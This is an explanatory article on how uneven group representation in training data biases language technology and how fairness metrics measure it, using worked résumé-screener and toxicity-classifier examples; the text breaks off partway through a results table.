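# Representation Imbalance in Training Data as a Source of Bias in Language Technology, and How to Measure It

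## What it means for a group to be unevenly represented in training text

Representation imbalance is uneven coverage of groups of people in the text that language software learns from. Most such software, from comment filters and résumé screeners to chatbots, now uses machine learning, in which a program called a model picks up statistical regularities from a large body of examples, its training data. The model can work worse for people, or treat them worse, if they wrote few of the examples or appear in them rarely or mainly in unpleasant contexts. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds these systems, usually discuss this problem as "bias".

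*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 NLP papers on bias and found that some used "racial bias" for the way text depicts a group, while others used it for the way a system treats a group's writing. These faults need separate names because a developer would look for them in different places and repair them differently.

### Who writes, who appears, and in what company

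Author share is the fraction of the training text that members of a group wrote. The classic case is that of part-of-speech taggers, programs that mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For decades they learned from newspaper text of the 1980s and 1990s, much of it from the *Wall Street Journal*. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, describe the typical writers of this text as white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class men, and cite experiments in which such taggers did significantly worse on text by people under 35 and by ethnic minorities. Authorship is also uneven in Wikipedia, a standard part of later training sets. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, put the male share of its editors at 87%.

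No register exists of the people who write web pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) came closer than most studies to providing one by collecting the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations rather than individuals, and most of those with an identifiable country were American or British. The researchers left out race and gender because people seldom state them on such pages and guessing would have risked errors.

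Mention share is the fraction of the text that refers to a group, whoever wrote it. It can vary independently of author share. For example, a corpus written by male journalists may contain many or few articles about women.

A skewed association exists when a group appears with a particular word or label more often than other groups do in the same data. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, give the example of texts that mention male doctors and female nurses more often than female doctors and male nurses. This skew can exist even when men and women have equal mention shares in the corpus.

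### How word counts become errors

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error over all the examples, so a group that supplied 1% of them accounts for about 1% of that average. The model can perform badly on that group's text and still have a low average error. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses praise from a teenager and disgust from an octogenarian. If older people wrote nearly all the training text, "sick" will have appeared mostly alongside words for illness and disgust, and the model will mistake the teenager's compliment for a complaint.

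Rarity can also affect the form in which a model receives a person's name. A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into units called tokens. Common words tend to get a token of their own, while rarer ones are split, so "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) tested first names from Florida's voter roll on 12 tokenizers associated with large language models. Among 7,469 of the more frequent names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. An increase of one standard deviation in a name's log frequency on the roll was associated with 2.94 times the odds of being a single token. At equal frequency and length, Black-associated names still had only 0.42 times the odds of White-associated ones. These frequencies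 come from the voter roll, and how often each name occurs in the models' training text is unknown. In three models given a hiring prompt, single-token names and otherwise similar split names also produced systematically different internal scores on qualities such as competence, although Nayeem and Rafiei do not treat splitting as the proven cause.

In a skewed association, the group word itself becomes evidence for a label. In an invented set of 10,000 comments, 1,000 (10%) are labeled "toxic". Term A, which names one group, appears in 200 comments, 20 of them labeled toxic. Term B, which names another group, appears in 20 comments, 12 of them labeled toxic.

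A simple classifier compares how often each word occurs in toxic and harmless comments. Term A occurs in 2% of both (20 of 1,000 toxic comments and 180 of 9,000 harmless ones), so it gives no information about toxicity. Term B occurs in 1.2% of the toxic comments (12 of 1,000) but only 0.09% of the harmless ones (8 of 9,000), a ratio of 13.5. Without considering its words, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 13.5 gives 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, so the classifier rates a comment that merely mentions group B as more likely toxic than not. Real classifiers weigh many words together and would not output exactly 60%, but term B would still raise their estimate, and comment-moderation systems have made this mistake with identity words.

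Suppose the developer notices that B is rare and collects more data. The result depends entirely on which data.

| Training set | Comments with B | Of these, toxic | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Plus 180 B comments in the same proportions | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Plus 100 harmless B comments | 120 | 12 | 10% |

The 180 extra comments make B as common as A but don't change the association between B and toxicity. They may even strengthen what the model learns, because a larger sample is better evidence for the association. The 95% confidence interval for B's toxic rate is about 39% to 78% with 20 comments, and 53% to 67% with 200. The 100 harmless comments lower B's toxic rate to the general rate, even though B remains rarer than A.

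A standard statistic for such skews is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, apply to pairs of group words and trait words:

PMI(g, t) = log [ P(g, t) / (P(g) × P(t)) ]

The numerator is the probability that group word g and trait t occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. With the label "toxic" as the trait, term A scores log 1 = 0, and term B scores log(0.0012 / (0.002 × 0.1)) = log 6, or about 2.6 in base 2. Adding the 180 proportional comments lowers term B's score only to 2.5, while adding the 100 harmless ones lowers it almost to zero.

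### Label bias and proxies

So far the example has assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that ten of the twelve B comments labeled "toxic" were harmless, and the annotators, the people who assigned the labels, misread them. B's real rate is then 2 in 20, the same as A's, and the data have label bias, which means that the training labels are systematically wrong for one group. Relabeling the comments would fix this, but adding more comments labeled by the same annotators would repeat the mistake.

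*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary colleagues. One improves a smile detector that misses women's smiles by adding pictures of women until the sexes are equal in number. The other has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job, and adding many more women to the data changes nothing. This is because the labels were human assessors' ratings, which were used as a proxy for real ability and already favoured men.

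Distinguishing label bias from a skewed association requires rereading the labelled comments, because counts alone can't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues define annotation bias as different labels for content of equivalent meaning, but they estimate it from labelled data as the largest gap between groups in the average label. In the invented example that gap is 50 percentage points, and it would be the same whether the comments about B were really nastier or the annotators had misjudged them.

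A proxy is a feature that reveals group membership without naming it. Hovy and Prabhumoye mention ZIP code and income, either of which can stand in for race. Text contains many proxies, such as a college, a club, a dialect word, or even the choice between "totally pumped" and "very excited". Deleting every explicit group term from the training data therefore does not remove all information about group membership. If past labels were unfavorable to members of the group, the model can learn to penalize mentions of the college instead.

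### Measuring representation

The basic measure is a ratio, which Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, define in this way:

representation ratio = group's share of the data / group's share of a reference population

A value of 1 means proportional coverage, and 0.5 means half that. Their paper gives figures for a list of first names and races drawn from US mortgage applications. White people made up 82.33% of the list and 59.30% of the census population, a ratio of 1.39. Black people made up 4.20% of the list and about 13.5% of the population, a ratio of 0.31.

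The numerator requires a way to tell who belongs to the group, and every available way goes wrong somewhere.

Counting the terms that refer to a group takes less work than other ways of measuring its representation. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for fairness tests, adds up all occurrences of each group's words and compares the resulting distribution with a reference. However, words have several senses ("black" is usually a colour), and writers often leave a majority identity unstated, so the count misses people who aren't labelled. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) supplements country and gender terms with software that finds personal names in Common Crawl text and looks each person up in Wikidata, a public database, for gender and country of birth. This method can count unlabelled people, but only if they are notable enough to have a Wikidata entry.

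Race can be estimated for more people using names alone. Shieh and colleagues use fractional counting: if 88% of the people called John on a reference list are White, each John in the text adds 0.88 to the White count and a total of 0.12 to the counts for other groups. If Black people are underrepresented on the list, as they are in the mortgage data, this method overestimates the White share of people with names common among Black people. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* corrects for this by scaling each group's counts on the list to match its census total before computing the percentages.

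Tools that infer gender from names have a similar weakness. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three of them on 11,999 marathon finishers who had reported their own gender. The best tool erred on 0.4% of European runners and 12.8% of Asian ones. Keeping only its most confident guesses (90% or higher) cut the errors among classified runners from 4.8% to 1.1% but left about a fifth of all runners unclassified. Given where the errors lay, the unclassified runners were probably disproportionately Asian, so an analyst who drops them introduces a new imbalance into the measurement.

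Researchers check the other methods against self-report, but most text comes with no statement of who wrote it, and writers who do describe themselves choose what to mention. The other methods can be very inaccurate for small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which US records, some with race imputed by algorithm, misclassified over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

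A dialect model estimates from the wording whether a text belongs to a variety such as African American English. Because it detects a way of writing, a count based on it leaves out members of the group who write in standard English and includes outsiders who use the dialect.

Choosing which population to use as the denominator is more a matter of judgement than of technique. Suppose a group forms 12% of a country's population, 5% of a firm's job applicants and 6% of the résumés in its training data. The ratio is 0.5 against the census and 1.2 against the applicants. Shah and colleagues tie the choice to the population on which the model will be used, so the same model may be biased in one application and unbiased in another. That seems right for predicting error rates, and it favours users or applicants over the census. But if the firm's reputation or advertisements kept the group from applying,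 a ratio of 1.2 hides that exclusion, which an auditor ought to find. The census or the pool of qualified workers is then the better denominator.

Small mistakes in the reference have large effects. *Measuring representation in clinical trials* simulated errors in the assumed share of women among eligible patients for 481 medical studies. An error of five percentage points led to the wrong conclusion about whether a study was representative in just under a quarter of them. Even a perfect ratio does not guarantee enough data. Suresh and Guttag observe that a group forming 5% of the population will form 5% of a faithful sample, which may still be too little for the model to serve it well, so measurements should include the absolute count as well as the ratio.

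### Where in training the imbalance enters

Modern language models learn in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words across a huge general corpus, mostly web text that developers have filtered by language and supposed quality. This filtering can remove more of some groups' writing than others'. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the English version of C4, a well-known pretraining corpus, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for one task, such as the 10,000 comments above. Navigli and colleagues stress that even an unbiased pretrained model would pick up the slant of its fine-tuning data. Because these datasets are small, a few dozen examples can determine how a model treats a rare word for a group.

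Chat models also go through post-training, in which example answers and ratings of the model's own answers shape how it responds to users. The people who write and rate those answers are also authors, and a group has a separate author share among them. A group's share of the pretraining text is therefore only one of several quantities that could explain how a finished chatbot treats that group.

### Harm through decisions and harm through portrayal

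Blodgett and colleagues use the now-standard distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Representational harm is easily confused with representation imbalance, which is a property of data, but a group with ample data can still be portrayed in demeaning ways. Suresh and Guttag illustrate both harms with a search engine that showed advertisements about criminal records disproportionately often when someone searched for African American names. The advertisements would cause allocational harm if a lender saw them and refused a loan as a result, but the stereotype would be a representational harm even if no lender ever saw them.

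*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides portrayal more finely. Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike, different from others, and distinguished by some trait, which may be flattering. Demeaning lowers a group's standing by setting it apart, without using a trait to define who belongs to it. Erasure disregards real differences, as when a text denies that bisexuality exists.

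The representation ratio can measure one kind of erasure in what a model writes. Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 chat models, using prompts that did not specify race or gender. When the prompt involved no difference in power, median ratios for minority racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, compared with 1.25 or above for White characters. When the prompt called for a star student helping a struggling one, minority names became more frequent, but chiefly in the weaker role. "Maria" was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times. Mention share therefore rose while the association grew worse. These counts come from models that have long been superseded, and they cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

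Harm through decisions is easier to count, but for a long time NLP researchers studied it less. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave unfair allocation as a motive, and only four proposed a technique to measure or reduce it. Some of the others studied stereotypes in word statistics and justified the work by a supposed effect on later uses such as résumé screening, but many never measured that effect.

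## The fairness metrics, worked through on one example

There are several reasonable ways to count the harm done by a system's decisions, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same software. For example, a hypothetical résumé screener reads 1,000 applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and either recommends each applicant for an interview or rejects them. It later turns out that 400 applicants in group A and 80 in group B were qualified for the job. The share of a group that is qualified is its base rate, so the base rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

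| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 320 | 48 |
| Qualified but rejected | 80 | 32 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 80 | 12 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 320 | 108 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 |

A developer who checked only accuracy, the share of correct decisions, would see little wrong. The screener is right about 640 of the 800 applicants in group A (80%) and 156 of the 200 in group B (78%). But accuracy counts correct acceptances and correct rejections together, which hides a problem in group B. Most of the screener's correct decisions there are rejections of unqualified applicants, who make up most of the group, and it wrongly rejects 32 of the 80 qualified applicants.

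### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest comparison ignores qualifications. A group's selection rate is the fraction of its members who receive the favourable decision:

selection rate = applicants recommended / all applicants

The rate is 400/800 = 0.50 for group A and 60/200 = 0.30 for group B. Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. The impact ratio measures how far a group falls short:

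impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

For group B the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) set out the four-fifths rule in its guidelines for employers. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged the group from applying, while a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting produced an unusual pool of candidates. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Rescinding them would not change how the ratio is calculated.

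*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the 0.8 threshold to legal precedent and tradition, and points out that no current evidence makes it a better marker of unfairness than 0.7 or 0.9. The impact ratio can also mislead when nearly everyone passes. If a screener recommended 99% of group A and 97% of group B, the ratio would be 0.98, although the screener would reject members of group B three times as often as members of group A.

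Demographic parity appeals to people who distrust the records of who is qualified, because it doesn't use them. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, also call it transparent and easy to calculate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

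*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) criticizes demographic parity because an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The paper adds that this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few or no members of a group. Suppose the screener has learned so little about group B that it recommends half of that group at random. The impact ratio rises to a perfect 1.00, but the screener now recommends only about 40 of the group's 80 qualified applicants, down from 48, along with about 60 unqualified ones.

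Their other objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect screener. A screener that recommended every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The impact ratio would be exactly 0.80, the lowest that passes the four-fifths rule.

### Error rates: equal opportunity and equalized odds

As Patty and Penn observe, a qualified applicant may care most about the true positive rate (TPR), which is the chance that the system recognises a qualified person as qualified:

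TPR = qualified applicants recommended / all qualified applicants

The TPR is 320/400 = 0.80 in group A and 48/80 = 0.60 in group B, a TPR gap of 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues give the name "equal opportunity" to the requirement that this gap be zero:

P(recommended | qualified, group A) = P(recommended | qualified, group B)

Equalized odds is stricter, and requires equal false positive rates (FPR) as well:

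FPR = unqualified applicants recommended / all unqualified applicants

The false positive rates are 80/400 = 0.20 for group A and 12/120 = 0.10 for group B. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so an unqualified member of group B could complain that equally unqualified members of group A were twice as likely to get an interview. When the positive label brings a penalty, as "toxic" does for the writer of a comment, the group with the higher false positive rate could complain instead.

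Unequal error rates can also change who applies. Patty and Penn point out that these errors alter the costs and benefits of acquiring a skill. A qualified member of group B has a 60% chance of a recommendation instead of 80%, so they have less reason to pay for training or to apply. If enough people respond this way, the group's base rate falls and the screener's low estimate of the group becomes accurate.

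Closing the TPR gap does not always help the worse-served group. The employer could discard a quarter of group A's recommendations at random, which would lower that group's TPR to 0.60 and close the gap, but group B would have no more recommendations than before.

Hardt and colleagues describe a less crude way to repair a finished model. They randomly change some of its decisions, at different rates in each group, and choose the rates that satisfy the chosen criterion with the fewest errors. For equalized odds in this example, with both kinds of error counted equally, this means withdrawing about 22% of group A's recommendations and recommending one in sixteen of the rejected applicants from group B. Both groups then have a TPR of 62.5% and an FPR of 15.6%. Accuracy falls to 73% in group A and 76% in group B.

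The employer bears part of that cost. Hardt and colleagues see this as a merit because it gives the employer a reason to collect data that improve predictions for every group. But the method requires knowing each applicant's group, and it can treat two identical applications differently. This conflicts with anti-classification, the principle that people with the same permitted traits should receive the same decision. Patty and Penn note that US employment law treats direct use of a trait such as race or gender as discrimination in its own right.

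Both error rates depend on knowing who was qualified, and employers rarely know this about the people they turned away. Their records usually contain someone's judgement instead, which may carry label bias. Suppose assessors wrongly marked 20 qualified members of group B as unqualified, and the screener rejected all 20. The group's real TPR is then 48 out of 100, and the gap is 32 points rather than 20. The impact ratio remains 0.60 because it does not use the labels.

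### Precision and calibration

An employer meets only the applicants whom the screener recommended, and wants to know how many of them can do the job. This share is the precision, or positive predictive value:

precision = qualified applicants recommended / all applicants recommended

Precision is 80% in both groups (320/400 in group A and 48/60 in group B), so the screener satisfies precision parity, which Chouldechova calls "predictive parity". Patty and Penn explain why a firm may want this. If the people it hired from one group were less often qualified than those from the other, the firm would have an incentive to consider group membership again when it later decided whom to promote and retain.

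Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same thing in each group:

P(qualified | score s, group A) = P(qualified | score s, group B), for every score s

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stronger version, in which the score must also be a correct probability. For example, 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 must be qualified. If we treat the invented screener's two outputs as scores, they are nearly but not exactly calibrated. A recommendation means an 80% chance of being qualified in either group, while a rejection means a 20% chance in group A (80 of 400) and a 23% chance in group B (32 of 140).

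A calibrated model can still violate precision parity. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, and above this cutoff most members of group A score 0.9 and most members of group B score 0.6. Precision will be higher in group A even if every score is a correct probability. Precision, selection rates and error rates all change with the cutoff, so research on comment moderation also uses metrics that don't depend on one.

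Both criteria suit a decision-maker who wants to rely on the output as it stands, but they are less useful for finding out whether a shortage of training data has hurt a group. Precision does not count the 32 qualified people in group B whom the screener rejected, and it would be very high if the screener recommended only the ten most obvious candidates from that group. In the example, precision is equal for the two groups, yet the screener misses 40% of the qualified applicants in group B and 20% in group A.

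### Why no screener can satisfy them all

Suppose the developer raises the screener's TPR in group B to 0.80 and accepts a rise in the false positive rate to 0.20, so that both groups have the same error rates. The screener now recommends 64 qualified and 24 unqualified members of group B, 88 in all. Equalized odds holds, and the impact ratio rises to 0.88, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But precision in group B falls from 80% to about 73% (64/88), because a smaller share of this group is qualified and the same error rates therefore produce fewer correct recommendations for each mistaken one.

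Chouldechova reduced the conflict to one equation. With p for the base rate, and the TPR written in place of one minus the false negative rate, it reads:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

In group A the three factors are 1, 0.25 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.20. In group B they are 0.67, 0.25 and 0.60, which multiply to 0.10. If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the screener never recommends an unqualified person. In that case, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group.

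This result does not justify the original TPR gap, because a better screener could close the gap and keep its precision, leaving only the false positive rates different. With a precision and TPR of 0.80, group B would have a false positive rate of about 0.13, or 16 unqualified people. The following table compares the possibilities, with group A's results unchanged.

| Screener | Recommended | TPR | FPR | Precision | Impact ratio |
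|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 800 | 80% | 20% | 80% | – |
| Group B, original | 60 of 200 | 60% | 10% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Group B, half at random | 100 of 200 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Group B, error rates of A | 88 of 200 | 80% | 20% | 73% | 0.88 |
| Group B, TPR and precision of A | 80 of 200 | 80% | 13% | 80% | 0.80 |

The original screener falls short of the last row because it separates qualified from unqualified people less well in group B. A developer might expect this if the training data contained few members of that group, but the metrics can't confirm the cause. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can have identical statistics on groups, decisions and outcomes even when their underlying dependencies and implications for fairness differ. To find out whether thin coverage, a skewed association or something else produced a gap, a developer has to run an experiment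 on the training data.

The impossibility results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated and its precision was equal for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from the same data and found that both sides were right. In this sample 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, so any cutoff with equal precision would produce some imbalance in the error rates.

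A high-risk rating brings a penalty, so a higher false positive rate harmed the group with the higher base rate. In hiring, where a positive prediction brings an interview, the same arithmetic tends to disadvantage the group with the lower base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem for scores. It covers calibration and two balance conditions. The first balance condition requires qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and the second requires the same for unqualified people. All three conditions can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

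The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so for each group

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

With group A's base rate of 0.5, this gives y = 1 − x. With group B's base rate of 0.4, it gives y = ⅔ × (1 − x). Both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person must score 0.

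An imperfect system might give only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. To be calibrated, it must give the higher score to half of group A and a third of group B. Qualified people then receive an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.60 in group B, while unqualified people average 0.32 and 0.27.

Equal base rates remove the conflict but don't guarantee a useful system. If half of each group were qualified, a system could meet all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.5, which wouldn't help the employer distinguish qualified candidates from unqualified ones. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges and interviewers as well as software.

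Patty and Penn warn that, outside the stated exceptions, such theorems show the criteria are impossible to reconcile, not just hard to reconcile. But in practice, the base rates come from labels. If the 20 people whom the assessors misjudged in the earlier variation were counted as qualified, group B's base rate would be 50%, the same as group A's, and the theorem would no longer rule out meeting the criteria together. An employer who defends a disparity by citing different base rates therefore needs evidence that the difference is real.

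### Small groups hide bias from measurement

Chance alone can make selection rates differ, so auditors test whether a gap is too large to be a likely accident. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and a two-sample z-test gives at least 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The test statistic is

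z = (s_A − s_B) / √[ s × (1 − s) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

where s_A and s_B are the groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate of both groups together. In the example s is 460/1,000 = 0.46, and z is 0.20/0.039, or about 5.1. If the screener treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times.

Suppose a smaller firm uses the same screener and receives 80 applications from group A and 20 from group B. The screener recommends 40 applicants from group A and 6 from group B. The selection rates are still 0.50 and 0.30, and the impact ratio is still 0.60, but z falls to 1.6. An auditor who requires both conditions would therefore not report adverse impact. If the screener's true long-run rates are 50% and 30%, an audit of this size will miss the disparity nearly two-thirds of the time.

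More applicants from group A would barely help. With 980 of them and the same 20 from group B, z is only 1.8, because 1/n_B dominates the formula. A model may learn less about an underrepresented group, and an auditor may also have too few cases from that group to show that the model treats its members worse.

The problem is worse for the TPR gap because only qualified applicants count towards it. In the full pool of 1,000, the 20-point TPR gap has a z of 3.9, compared with 5.1 for the equal gap in selection rates. In the small pool, group B has eight qualified members. If the screener recommended five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the TPR would run from about 31% to 86%, a range that includes both very poor and very good performance. A non-significant result in a small group is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair.

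The EEOC's guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Larger samples help, but combining different jobs can hide adverse impact in some of them. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that uses online games to screen applicants for many employers. Across all positions, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but 17.6% of the individual positions tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

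Running hundreds of tests produces some positive results by chance, and correcting for this gave a figure of 10.6%. The uncorrected figure overstates how many positions are a problem, but the correction can miss real disparities at positions with few applicants, so an auditor should report both.

Wilson and colleagues found that 21 of 28 sets of results from studies of fairness in hiring software consisted of single figures, without a confidence interval or any other measure of variability. They then reanalysed an older experiment in which GritLM, a language model, ranked equivalent résumés carrying different names. The average impact ratio between White and Black men was 0.763, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.768. Such name-swap audits often call for different statistical tests, because the same résumé appears in both groups.

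That narrow interval describes only the average. Ratios in individual screening scenarios ranged from 0.042 to 1.0, and 55% were below 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.666, which Wilson and colleagues derived from a significance test, only 21% would count as discriminatory. An employer deciding whether to use such a model needs to know the spread as well as the average, and should be wary of a conclusion that depends so heavily on the cutoff.

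### Subgroups and missing demographic data

A screener can pass a fairness test for race and another for gender and still disadvantage people of a particular race and gender. In the version of the example where group B has the same error rates as group A, suppose that half of each group are women. The screener recommends 200 of the 400 men and 200 of the 400 women in group A, and 54 of the 100 men and 34 of the 100 women in group B.

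The impact ratio for group B is still 0.88. For women it is 0.92, with 234 of 500 women recommended compared with 254 of 500 men. But women in group B have a selection rate of 0.34, only 0.63 times the rate for men in group B, the most selected subgroup, and an auditor who checked one trait at a time would miss this gap.

The EEOC's guidelines call for employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but don't mention combinations of the two. Zhang and colleagues list intersectional coverage, which means coverage of such combinations, among the areas in which datasets for testing language models need to improve. Checking every combination can leave too few people in each subgroup. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so a pool of 1,000 applicants would average 25 people per subgroup, with far fewer in the rarest. It is usually better to choose a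 few combinations in advance, based on known patterns of discrimination, than to test all 40, because some results may be significant only by chance.

All of these calculations also assume that the auditor knows each person's group. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it, and examined only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact, because the figures exclude affected applicants who did not report their race and positions below the minimum. Employers may soon hold even less of this information. *The Big Ten*, the law firm Constangy's summary of the EEOC's agenda, lists a proposal to rescind record-keeping requirements alongside the plan to withdraw the guidelines.

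If people withhold their race at random, the impact ratio stays about the same, but the estimate is less precise. In the invented example, z would fall from 5.1 to 3.2 if 40% of each group answered. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the answers from group A are representative, but the 80 members of group B who state their race include 40 whom the screener recommended and 40 whom it rejected. Group B's measured selection rate is then 0.50, the same as group A's, so the auditor finds an impact ratio of 1.00 when the real one is 0.60.

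Inferring group membership from names introduces a different error. Suppose a tool labels a quarter of group B as group A and a tenth of group A as group B, and its errors are independent of the screener's decisions. Because group A is so much larger, that tenth is 80 people, more than a third of the 230 labeled as group B. Group A's higher selection rate among those 80 people raises the measured impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.76. With a somewhat less accurate tool, the same screener would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

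## Comment moderation: identity words that classifiers learned to treat as toxic

The best-documented case of a skewed association comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that trained a classifier to detect "toxic" comments, defined as rude or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this error to the training data, 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not.

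The researchers listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. A classifier needs the reverse probability, that a comment is toxic given that it contains the word, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576), or about 370 of roughly 640. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 68%. The same calculation for other terms gives a wide range.

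| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied toxic share among comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A low mention share cannot explain this pattern, because "gay" was about 17 times as common as "heterosexual", yet it was "heterosexual" that skewed toward harmless comments. Absolute numbers still mattered, since Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that could take context into account but had only about 270 harmless comments from which to learn that "gay" is not an insult in itself.

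### The balancing experiment

To test their explanation, Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages containing the terms with the strongest skews, until the toxic share among comments with each term matched that of the whole dataset. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. The 4,620 added passages, equal to 3.6% of the original data, came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless. A check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%.

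Adding text of any kind might have helped, so they also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages. They trained every version ten times because training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different classifiers.

The main test used 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. Each sentence was a template, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" or "I hate all [term]", filled in with an identity term. Because every term went into the same templates, any difference in scores between terms had to come from the terms themselves.

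They summarised the differences with a metric based on equalized odds, the error rate equality difference. Its version for false positives, which here are harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic, is

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences, FPR_t is the rate on sentences with term t, and the sum runs over all terms. If three equally common terms had rates of 25%, 5% and 0%, the overall rate would be 10% and the sum would be 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. A classifier that made this error equally often for every term would score zero. The table also gives the AUC, a measure of how well scores separate toxic from harmless text, for which 1 is perfect.

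| Training data | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | AUC on template sentences | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
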